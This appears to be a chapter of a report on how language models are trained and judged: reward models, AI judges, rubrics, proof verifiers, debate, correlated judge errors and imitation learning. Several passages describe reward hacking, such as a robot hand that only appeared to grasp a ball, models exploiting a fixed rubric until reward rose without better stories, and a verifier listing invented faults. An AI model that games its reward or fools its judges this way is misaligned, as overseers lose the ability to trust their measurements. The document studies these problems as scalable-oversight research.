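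The peak gold score closely followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. On the square-root curve, repeating the improvement gained by going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons in total. This happens for the same reason as with the campaign's scripts, where the best candidate's lead grew very slowly with the number of candidates. Aouad and colleagues describe the whole problem as choosing the best of many random draws with unreliable information about which is best.

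The curve kept its shape when the researchers randomly reversed 33.6% of the labels, as one would expect if noise averages out. They made each mistake independently, so the experiment didn't test mistakes that raters share. It also tested only ways of choosing among answers that a fixed policy had already written, without training the policy.

In all these experiments, the gold model is right by definition. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because the curves don't measure how the labels themselves depart from what people want, only how a proxy departs from the labels. Finding the peak also requires the gold score. The campaign could instead stop training when fresh raters no longer preferred the new conversations to the old ones. But if all the raters favoured confident speakers, they could keep preferring the new conversations long after voters had stopped learning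 anything from them.

### Trained reward models and AI judges

Developers can also ask a general language model which of two answers is better, without training it specifically on human choices. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares its trained reward models with such AI judges on seven benchmarks. The figures are percentages, and the two judges were leading models in 2024.

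| Benchmark | Reward model, 0.6 billion parameters | Reward model, 8 billion | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (chat, safety, reasoning) | 85.2 | 93.7 | 86.7 | 84.2 |
| RewardBench 2 (harder version) | 61.3 | 78.2 | 64.9 | 64.7 |
| PPE Preference (real users' choices) | 65.3 | 70.6 | 67.7 | 67.3 |
| PPE Correctness (right or wrong answers) | 68.3 | 75.1 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
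| RMB (includes picking the best of several) | 74.5 | 81.2 | 73.8 | 70.6 |
| RM-Bench (resisting style) | 74.4 | 82.6 | 73.1 | 74.5 |
| JudgeBench (difficult questions) | 67.6 | 73.4 | 59.8 | 64.8 |
| Average | 70.9 | 79.3 | 70.4 | 70.8 |

The reward model with 8 billion parameters beat both judges on every benchmark. The smallest reward model roughly matched the judges on average, although GPT-4o predicted real users' choices better. Judges that reason at length before deciding did best on RM-Bench, which tests whether an attractive style can hide a worse answer. One with 32 billion parameters scored 83.9, beating the 8-billion-parameter reward model in the table. Newer judges may well do better on other benchmarks too.

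Asking the same judge many times helped little. J1, a judge with 70 billion parameters, scored 66.3 on real users' choices with one verdict and 67.0 with the majority of 32. On answers that were either right or wrong, its score rose from 72.9 to 73.7. If its mistakes had been independent, 32 votes would have raised the score far more. Different judges can also share mistakes. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on pairs in which the worse answer looks better, and on average their verdicts matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time.

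The table's comparison between reward models and AI judges is less clear-cut than it looks, because AI judges helped to train the reward models. Liu and colleagues had people label a core set of comparisons. Several language models then labelled similar ones, using the human decisions as examples, and the team combined their votes to limit any single model's bias. The team repeated this in rounds, each concentrating on the kinds of comparison that the current reward model got wrong. A later stage filtered tens of millions of further pairs without human help, and the final training set had 26 million pairs.

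Benchmarks for reward models are proxies as well. Liu and colleagues found that as earlier reward models' scores on RewardBench rose from about 80 to over 90, their scores on other tests did not consistently improve. Sixteen of the top twenty models were derived from the same model or used very similar training data.

### What the rater could not see

A reward model trained on a few thousand human choices can produce millions of scores, each almost immediately. This is far cheaper and faster than asking people for every score, and the model also averages out many of the raters' independent mistakes. Cost, delay and rater error were the main obstacles to training for goals that people recognize on sight, such as a backflip or a polite tone, and reward models have largely removed them.

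Adding raters does little about errors that none of them can see. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to appear to grasp a ball. More raters watching the same video would have rewarded the same trick. A rater who spends a minute reading a conversation can tell whether an explanation was clear and friendly, but often can't tell whether it was true. A model trained on these judgments may sometimes correct such a mistake if it knows more than the rater, but the results on reward modelling give little assurance that it will.

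However, the judgments don't have to be quick. On the curve Aouad and colleagues fitted, a developer who cut 300,000 comparisons to 30,000 would keep two-thirds of the improvement gained since the first 600. Raters could then spend ten times as long on each comparison for the same money. Liu and colleagues did something like this for their core set, requiring raters to look up factual claims and have code run before deciding. If the extra time reduced the shared mistakes from a fifth of the pairs to a tenth, the ceiling would rise from 80% to 90%, which no number of quick judgments could achieve. A rater with an hour per transcript could check every claim the model made to Bob, but still couldn't see what he would remember three months later.

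## AI judges, rubrics and assisted evaluation

Paying someone to spend an hour on every transcript soon becomes expensive, but a language model can do a similar amount of reading and checking in minutes, so developers often get the reward from an AI judge. A judge that reads a transcript once and scores it out of ten makes many of the same mistakes as a hurried person. It can do better with more time per verdict, a chance to try the product, a reference answer, or a list of criteria.

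### More time and a closer look

One improvement that takes little extra compute is to stop rounding the judge's marks. Before a language model gives a mark from 1 to 10, it assigns a probability to each possible mark. Suppose a judge assigns one solution a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another a 90% chance of a 7 and a 10% chance of an 8. An ordinary judge would give both a 7. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the averages, 7.4 and 7.1, which break the tie. It also repeats each evaluation and judges different criteria separately.

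When Kwok and colleagues used their verifier to pick the best of several candidate solutions, the system scored 86.5% on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, and 78.2% on SWE-bench Verified. These scores depend on both the verifier and the model that wrote the solutions. They also used the verifier's marks as a reward, and models learned robotics and mathematics tasks from fewer attempts.

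More computation helps less when the judge can't see the fault. A game's code may look fine even though the game freezes on the second screen. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent click and type its way through websites and gave the recordings to a judge. They tested this method on 6,858 pairs of websites that real users had compared. With only the code, the judge (Gemini 3 Flash) agreed with the users 65.6% of the time. A screenshot raised this to 67.6% and a recording to 69.1%. The recordings didn't help another judge, GPT-5.6 Luna.

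The team also tested whether judges could tell if a game met a stated requirement, such as letting the player stand on platforms. Accuracy rose from 77.0% with code alone to 81.6% with interaction. But 323 of the 412 requirements were broken, so a judge that always answered "broken" would score 78% if every requirement counted equally. The repair results are stronger evidence that interaction helps. Agents fixed 75.5% of broken requirements within five attempts when the feedback came from using the game, and 55.4% when it came from reading the code.

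### One rubric reward from start to finish

A rubric splits a vague question, such as whether an answer is good, into smaller ones that a judge can answer more reliably. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train one seven-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical questions and another on a similar number of science questions.

Each question came with a reference answer. A stronger language model read both and wrote a rubric for that question, on average about seven criteria labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The model in training then wrote 16 answers to the question, and a judge, GPT-4o-mini, assessed each of them. In one version of the method, the judge decided separately whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was

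r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. GRPO then compared the 16 rewards and updated the model, just as it does with rewards from an answer key. An answer key is in fact a special case of the formula, with a single criterion.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives a total deficit of 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table shows how two invented answers score under the team's weights. One does the arithmetic and recommends all 780 units, and the other recommends 150 and explains why but skips the arithmetic.

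| Criterion | Weight | Full 780 units | Safe 150 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | Yes |
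| Reward | 5.3 in total | 2.7 / 5.3 = 0.51 | 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49 |

The dangerous answer scores slightly higher than the safe one, even though every verdict in the table is reasonable, because a weighted sum lets several minor merits offset a fatal mistake. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights could be brittle, and they got better results by giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score.

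They compared several sources of reward on 1,000 test questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by doctors.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Judge gives a mark after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge uses a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
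| Judge uses a rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Adding either a rubric or a reference answer improved on the plain mark by about eight points, and adding both improved on it by twelve. Fixed criteria applied to every question, such as being concise, worked less well because they didn't cover what mattered for each question.

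Part of the gain may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly, since the same model was the judge in both training and evaluation. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with known answers, provides a more independent check. On that test, training with rubrics led to scores up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than training on plain marks, compared with up to 31% higher on HealthBench.

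Rubrics don't always beat reward models trained on human choices. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on general requests with different rewards. The model averaged 28.8 on five benchmarks with a strong reward model and 28.3 with GPT-4o-mini judging by rubric. Their own method scored 31.1 without using a judge during training. Instead, a program checked whether an answer contained keywords from reference answers in the right order, and whether it matched their length and formatting. The result suggests that much of a judge's value can come from the reference answer. It also shows how easily a developer can replace judging quality with checking for the right words.

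Developers can use a rubric and an answer key together. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalize bad steps in a mathematical solution even when its final answer is right.

A judge can also locate a fault, which helps with credit assignment. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a judge trace each failure of a web application to the lines of code that probably caused it. If the application scored below average for its group, the training update for those lines was three times as strong. With this training, the model's pass rate on a benchmark of interactive applications rose from about 27% to 41%.

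### Is checking easier than doing?

All these methods assume that a model can recognize good work more easily than it can produce it. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. People also find it easier to review a paper than to write it, and they can tell whether software is useful to them without being able to program.

Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. This doesn't show that checking is easier than finding in general, because NP by definition includes only problems whose solutions are quick to check. For some problems outside NP, checking is harder than finding. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop.

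Those who argue that checking work is easier than doing it reply that nobody has to accept work that is hard to check. Multiplying two 300-digit prime numbers is easy, but nobody knows a quick way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. If the buyer also insists on getting the two primes, the check is quick. Similarly, a client can send back a confusing program and ask for a clear one.

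This works as long as the producer can supply evidence that settles the question. A contractor's code may do everything the client asked for and still have a security hole. Once someone points out the hole, the client can usually confirm it, perhaps by watching an attack succeed. But confirming that no holes remain requires ruling out every possible attack, so the client can keep fixing holes without ever knowing whether any are left.

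The examples from everyday life may also be a biased sample, because people mostly delegate work they can check. And they often accept a check that catches only some of the problems. Peer review would look much harder if reviewers had to find every error in a paper. A partial check is enough for many purposes, since a decent chance of getting caught deters most fraud. But partial checks are less reassuring in training, where the algorithm reinforces whatever gets past the judge.

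Some questions about an assistant's conversation with Bob are easier for judges to check than others. If one judge flags a false claim in the transcript, another can look it up and confirm that it is false. Showing that the assistant did not mislead Bob over the whole conversation is much harder, because it could have misled him by leaving something out.

### Testing the gap on stories

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, turned the gap into something they could measure. A model writes N answers, compares them in pairs, and picks the one that wins most often. Then

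gap = average quality of the answer it picks − average quality of a single answer

In a test on short fiction, two small models picked stories from their own output that GPT-5.2 rated higher than their average story, even when they chose between only two (N = 2). The gap grew with N and was wider for the model with eight billion parameters than for the one with four billion.

This definition requires less than the claim that checking is easier than doing. A model that picks at random has a gap of zero, so any skill at picking produces a positive gap. If the model's ranking of eight stories had a correlation of only 0.2 with their quality, its top-ranked story would still be about 0.28 standard deviations better than average (0.2 × 1.42).

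That may be enough to train on, but the model can exploit the judge's weaknesses. When Motwani and colleagues trained the smaller model with a fixed rubric, its reward rose almost to the maximum, but its stories did not consistently improve. They also trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 training steps and then fell.

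They addressed this by repeatedly changing the scoring criteria. Every 100 steps they added a criterion and gave it half of the total weight, dividing the other half equally among the earlier ones. With five criteria, the newest counts for 1/2 and the other four for 1/8 each. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compared stories in pairs instead of scoring them individually. Eight stories make 28 pairs, so judging them on 13 criteria takes 364 comparisons per prompt.

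Training against the fixed rubric stopped helping within a few hundred steps, while this version was still improving after 1,000. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On HealthBench, the method improved the score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for the rubric method of Gunjal and colleagues.

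The human comparison is good evidence because the annotators took no part in training. A small model improved at a task with no right answer, using no better judge than itself. But fiction is a favourable case for this kind of training, because readers can judge a story from the text alone.

### A checker for proofs, and a check on the checker

Rewarding only the final answer, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, doesn't work for mathematical proofs, because the reasoning itself has to be checked. Formal proof checkers exist, but mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a judge for such proofs and then used it to train a model that writes them.

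They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an existing model attempt proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, one with minor errors 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The judge, which they call a verifier, had to list a proof's faults and then predict the score. Its reward was

R = 1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 gets the full reward even if it invented the faults it lists. The team therefore had experts grade the verifier's reports and trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so that inventing faults lowered the reward. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though the verifier's scores were no more accurate than before. Both figures came from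 the meta-verifier, so they could overstate the improvement.

The model that writes the proofs also had to assess its own work. Its reward was

R = 0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

If a proof is worthless, the model receives a reward of 0.24 for admitting this and correctly explaining why, but nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. If the proof has a minor error, the reward is 0.62 for an honest report and at most 0.50 for a claim of perfection. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment receives the full reward of 1.

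As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, so the team ran the verifier many times on each proof and had the meta-verifier check every fault it reported. If enough of the reports with the lowest score held up, the proof got that score. If none of the reported faults was real, it got a score of 1. The team sent unclear cases to a person or dropped them from the dataset. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and the team reports that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks. The procedure relies on the fact that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding it, which is the undisputed part of the generation-verification gap.

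For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and 64 reviews of each, then repeatedly revised the best ones. Mathematicians assessed the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

Passing 64 reviews is strong evidence that a proof is correct if each review has an independent chance of catching a fault. A fault that a single review catches 5% of the time would escape all 64 about 4% of the time (0.95⁶⁴). But if the verifier can't recognize that kind of fault, the proof passes however many reviews it gets. The experts' assessments are therefore important evidence that such blind spots were rare, at least on competition problems.

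Before this work, developers had no quick and reliable way to score proofs written in ordinary language. The verifier provided one, starting from a limited number of expert judgments. This extended what training can reward, but it needed no new way of observing the world, because an expert with enough time can tell whether a proof is valid by reading it.

### Critique and debate

An AI system can also help a person judge while leaving the verdict to them. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them. Evaluators can check each suggested flaw against the original text, so a wrong critique wastes some time but does little other harm.

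In a debate, two systems or people argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, which gives each side a reason to expose the other's mistakes. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) tested this with human debaters. The judges answered questions about a long story they hadn't read, while the debaters had read it and could quote from it. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

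*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for people who saw neither the story nor a debate. When weaker language models were the judges, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

These results depend partly on the debaters having a text that the judge lacks. A quotation from it is easy to verify and often decides the debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested AI judges on more kinds of task in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate always beat advice from a single model that might be arguing for the wrong answer. But it reliably beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had information the judge didn't. Results were mixed on mathematics and logic, where everyone sees the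 same problem.

Debate could help a rater assess the conversation with Bob, since one side could point to the sentence that misled him and the other could defend it.

### Mistakes that judges share

If one judge isn't reliable enough, a developer can ask several and take a vote. As with human raters, this helps only as far as their mistakes are independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

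n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. They used five open models, each with two kinds of prompt, as a panel of ten. The correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

Stronger judges made fewer mistakes but shared more of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs in a sample from RewardBench, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Although the three come from different companies, they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote of three judges with 92% accuracy would be right 98% of the time, but this panel's majority was right only 93% of the time. On a set of safety comparisons, the majority was right 68% of the time, slightly below the average judge's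 71%.

Some of these shared mistakes may be errors in the benchmark's labels, since good judges would all disagree with a wrong label. This makes little difference for training. If the labels are wrong and a developer trusts them, the developer is measuring the judges against the wrong target. If the labels are right, the judges share a weakness that the model can learn to exploit. Adding weaker judges helped in some cases. The majority vote of the three strong judges did best on RewardBench, but a mixed panel of eleven did best on the safety comparisons, with 71%.

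Developers can correct for a judge's errors by having people label some of the same answers. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2025) that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

The reason is fairly simple. With unlimited free verdicts from a judge, the best correction reduces the number of human labels to a fraction

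1 − ρ²

of what it would otherwise be, where ρ is now the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. A judge that accepts every answer fits this description, but its verdicts contain no information, so it saves nothing. In the best case, the judge catches every wrong answer and rejects some right ones too. Then ρ² is 0.44, and an evaluation that needed 1,000 human labels still needs about 556.

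The theorem matters most for the newest models, because no better model is available to judge them. It doesn't apply when having a reference answer or being able to run the code makes the judge more accurate than the model. The theorem is also about measuring a model's average accuracy, whereas a judge used in training can be useful without being very accurate. In Rad and colleagues' model of training with a noisy checker, training still eliminates wrong answers as long as the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

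That result assumes that errors are random, but a judge's errors often aren't. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes evidence that judges often replace the criteria in their instructions with their own interpretation, and that they confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance with each other. As a result, a rubric with ten criteria may measure far fewer than ten distinct qualities.

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) wanted an AI companion to sound human, so they trained a reward model to tell replies written by people from replies written by a machine. The reward model was first trained on replies without the surrounding conversation, and it learned to recognize superficial features of style. The companion trained on its scores wrote replies that sounded human but didn't fit the conversation. The team then added the conversation to the reward model's training data,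 and sometimes swapped in a user's message from a different dialogue so that style alone wasn't enough to classify a reply.

The team had noticed the problem because a reply that doesn't fit the conversation is obvious to any reader. Whether a reply is empathetic is harder to check, since the same words may comfort one user and seem intrusive to another. They thought human annotators would drift towards their own preferences, so they had a language model infer what each user wanted and rate replies from that user's point of view. The people who had annotated the original conversations then checked the results.

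### What more thought can settle

A judge with more time, tools and criteria can answer a question if the evidence already exists and the judge only has to find it and reason about it correctly. Examples include whether a proof is valid, whether a website works, whether a transcript contains a false claim, and whether a recommended dose agrees with medical guidelines. Scoring these was slow or expensive because it took skilled people a long time, and a model that can do their work makes it faster and cheaper.

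Even careful reasoning cannot replace observing the outcome. In 1987, a careful judge who had read everything published about encainide would probably have approved it for heart attack survivors, because nobody had yet run the trial that revealed the harm. Similarly, a judge can check whether the bison and broccoli diet in Wei's example contains enough vitamins, but not what ten years of it would do to people.

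An AI judge can predict such an outcome, and may do it well if there are records of many similar cases. It then has the same limits as a surrogate index. A more capable model can use the records better, but can't add the missing cases.

Most of the hard-to-measure goals in Christiano's table involve both kinds of question. An auditor can learn a lot about how much real control a person has over their wealth by reading the contracts. Whether a policy prevented crime depends on what happened in the districts that tried it. To help Bob work out what is true, an assistant has to give him accurate and relevant information, and a good judge can check much of that from the transcript. But someone still has to ask Bob to find out whether he understands the election better afterwards.

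## Imitation of human text and behaviour

A developer who can't score advice can still train a model to copy people who give good advice. Imitation trains the model to reproduce what people wrote or did, without anyone scoring the result. Pretraining is imitation on an enormous scale. Developers usually follow it with a smaller round called supervised fine-tuning, which uses examples of the answers they want from the finished model.

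### One doctor's reply

Suppose a woman of 68 with weak kidneys asks on a website whether she can take ibuprofen every day for a painful knee. A doctor answers, "With your kidneys, I would avoid ibuprofen and try paracetamol first." Nobody finds out whether she follows the advice or what happens to her kidneys, so a developer has no health outcome to use as a reward. Imitation needs only the reply. The algorithm minimizes

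loss = −Σ log π(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1}), for t from 1 to T

where w_t is token number t, T is the number of tokens, and π is the probability the model gave that token after reading everything before it. If the model gives "avoid" a probability of 5%, that word adds 3.0 to the loss. At 60% it adds only 0.5. The update is

change in weights ∝ Σ ∇ log π(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1})

This is the reinforcement learning rule without the multiplier r − b. Every token the doctor wrote counts as correct. Each token also has its own target, so there is no credit assignment problem. At Ord's estimate of about 3 bits per token, a 300-token reply could provide about 900 bits, while a single pass or fail for the same reply provides at most one bit.

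None of those bits comes from the woman's kidneys, but the reply is still informative about them because the doctor has studied the subject, read about trials and seen how earlier patients fared. Imitation lets a model benefit from slow feedback that people have already received, without waiting for it again. But it also copies beliefs that nobody has tested properly, so a model trained on what heart specialists wrote in 1988 would probably have recommended encainide.

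### Skill, surface and mixture

A model could learn to predict the word "avoid" by learning what ibuprofen does to damaged kidneys, or by learning only that "avoid" often follows "with your kidneys, I would". The word pattern fails when a patient asks about a cold remedy that contains ibuprofen under a brand name. A large collection of text includes many such cases, so learning the pharmacology eventually lowers the loss further. But it doesn't lower the loss in cases where the word pattern predicts just as well.

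Chess provides some evidence that imitation can teach real skill. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the text of human games, without giving them the rules or showing them a board. The models played about as well as a decent amateur. Memorizing games would not have helped them much, because nearly every game is new after about move 15.

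Some of what the doctor knows may be missing from the text. If the doctor had already seen the woman's blood tests, the reply depends on them. A model trained on the reply without the results can learn to sound as certain as someone who has read them.

The text also comes from good and bad advisers. If k people are equally likely to have answered a question, the model with the lowest loss gives each answer the average of their probabilities:

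π(y | x) = (1/k) × Σ πᵢ(y | x)

Suppose 70% of the people who answer questions like the woman's say to avoid ibuprofen and 30% say it's fine. A model that has learned this perfectly will produce the second answer 30% of the time. The proportions change if the context shows who is writing. Zhang and colleagues found that their model's internal representation of a game reflected the identity of the players, although nobody had labelled them. A medical model may likewise continue an exchange as a specialist would if it is carefully worded, or as a careless person would if it is not.

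### Choosing whom to imitate

Developers can improve the mixture by removing poor examples. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of online chess games that researchers can filter by the players' Elo ratings. These ratings come from wins and losses, so the filter relies on the kind of quick, accurate score that imitation was supposed to make unnecessary.

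Doctors' advice has no standard measure of quality comparable to Elo ratings in chess. A developer could select replies for a model to imitate using a proxy, such as the writer's qualifications, readers' votes or a reward model's score. If votes and quality both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, keeping the top 10% of replies by votes raises average quality by 0.5 × 1.76 = 0.88 standard deviations.

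Filtering by a proxy optimizes for it less strongly than using it as a reward, because the developer selects only once, from replies people have already written. Still, the filter keeps any flaws that voters reward, such as unjustified confidence, and some people will have written their replies to win votes.

A developer can also keep all the replies and put a quality label in front of each one. The model learns to write both good and bad replies, and the developer asks for the best label when people use it. This preserves more data and lets the model learn how good and bad replies differ. But the developer still needs a way to judge quality, and if the labels come from votes, the model learns to write popular replies.

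### When a copy beats its teachers

A model that exactly reproduces a mixture of people's behaviour performs, on average, at the average of their results, so it can't outperform the best of them. If three chess players find the best move in 50%, 55% and 60% of positions, a perfect copy of an equal mixture of the three finds it in 55%.

The solution is to change how the model picks from its own probabilities, using a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move as often as it predicts people would, and near 0 it almost always picks the move with the highest probability. If each of the three players makes different mistakes, the best move usually has the highest probability, and a model at low temperature can find it far more often than any of them. Zhang and colleagues prove that this works like a majority vote, and they call the result transcendence.

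Researchers trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, and tested each in 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass those players. The researchers think a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. Stronger players' moves varied less in the positions they could compare, which fits this explanation.

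The gain came mostly from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. A player of this level often plays reasonably until one blunder, and the vote removes many blunders.

Transcendence can also occur when people are good at different things. Zhang and colleagues prove this for experts who are right in their own field and guess at random elsewhere, because the random guesses are spread over many answers and the specialist's answer becomes the most common. But people outside their field rarely guess at random. Many believe the same myths, and if they outnumber the specialists in the training text, a low temperature makes the model repeat the myth consistently.

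Like a reward model, imitation can remove the mistakes people make independently but not the ones they share. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and claim no evidence that it produces solutions beyond a human expert's. A medical model could plausibly give the profession's standard advice more reliably than a tired doctor, including when that advice is wrong.

### Small errors over long tasks

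Imitation has another weakness on tasks with many steps. The examples show what an expert does in situations the expert encountered. Once the model makes a mistake, it may face a situation that none of the examples cover and make another mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the classic result. If a model errs with probability ε per step in the expert's situations, then over T steps its own mistakes can add a cost of up to

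εT²

The square appears because a mistake can happen at any of T steps and spoil all the steps after it. Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The model attempts the task, an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the developer adds those answers to the training data and repeats the process. The extra cost is then about

u × εT

where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If experts can recover quickly, u is small. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

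The table uses ε = 0.01. Its middle column comes from a formula that Ross and colleagues cite for one problem, in which a slip makes every later answer wrong until a second slip happens to correct it.

| Steps (T) | With corrections, u = 1 | Example problem | Worst-case bound for plain copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 29 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 476 | 10,000 |

At 100 steps, the bound is 100 mistakes for plain copying and 1 for the other method. At 1,000 steps, the bound for plain copying is higher than the number of steps, so it doesn't limit how many mistakes the model can make. In the example problem, the model is wrong almost half the time.

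Language models write thousands of tokens without falling apart like this, and a newer theory helps to explain why. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed imitation with the same logarithmic loss that developers use for next-token prediction. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the model falls short of the expert's total reward by at most

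8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n

Here n is the number of complete demonstrations, R is the largest possible total reward, and |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent. The length of the task doesn't appear. With R = 1, a million possible policies and δ = 0.05, about 14,000 demonstrations keep the shortfall to 0.01, whether each has ten steps or ten thousand.

The older bound takes the error rate per step as given. But a longer demonstration contains more examples of the same policy, so this rate can fall as length increases. For this to happen, the model must use the same weights at every step, as language models do, the expert's policy must be one the model can represent, and the total reward must stay within a fixed limit. If every step can earn up to 1, R grows with the length and so does the shortfall. If the expert also varies their actions at random, the number of demonstrations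 needed can again grow with the square of the length.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. As predicted, the imitator did no worse on longer tasks when the total reward stayed on the same scale. Their results for text were similar but less clear.

The condition that the network can represent the expert is the hardest to meet for human text, since no network exactly represents the policies of everyone who writes. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) proves that without this condition, errors again grow with length under any next-token training objective. Other methods could avoid this in principle, but they face a trade-off between data and computing time. Imitation therefore doesn't inevitably lead to compounding errors, but a developer can't assume that a model that writes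 good short replies will also do long tasks well.

### Why developers add reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so the model encounters the situations its mistakes lead to. DAgger also exposes the model to these situations, but it uses an expert's corrections instead of a score. Training on a score also lets the model perform better than all the people it copied.

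Imitation still has to come first, because a language model without pretraining would earn almost no rewards to learn from. Shen and colleagues measured how much pretraining affects later reinforcement learning. They trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, gave them examples of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles that a program could check. Models with a lower loss on human games did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and those trained on more games improved faster during it. A one-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern on mathematics.

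The best way to divide computing between imitating people and reinforcement learning changed with the total budget. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Once the model could imitate people reasonably well, more practice improved its results on the puzzles more than further imitation did.

### How much of training is now reinforcement learning?

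Companies have moved in the same direction, though few publish exact figures. Stephanie Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, cautions against reading the company's chart too precisely, since its vertical axis had no labels.

Better data exist for Olmo 3, a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the final training of the 32-billion-parameter base model took 1,120,912 GPU-hours, counting pretraining and a round of fine-tuning on reasoning examples. Turning it into the finished reasoning model took another 96,561 GPU-hours, about 8% of the total. Most of the energy in this last stage went into generating reinforcement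 learning attempts, which averaged over 10,000 tokens each.

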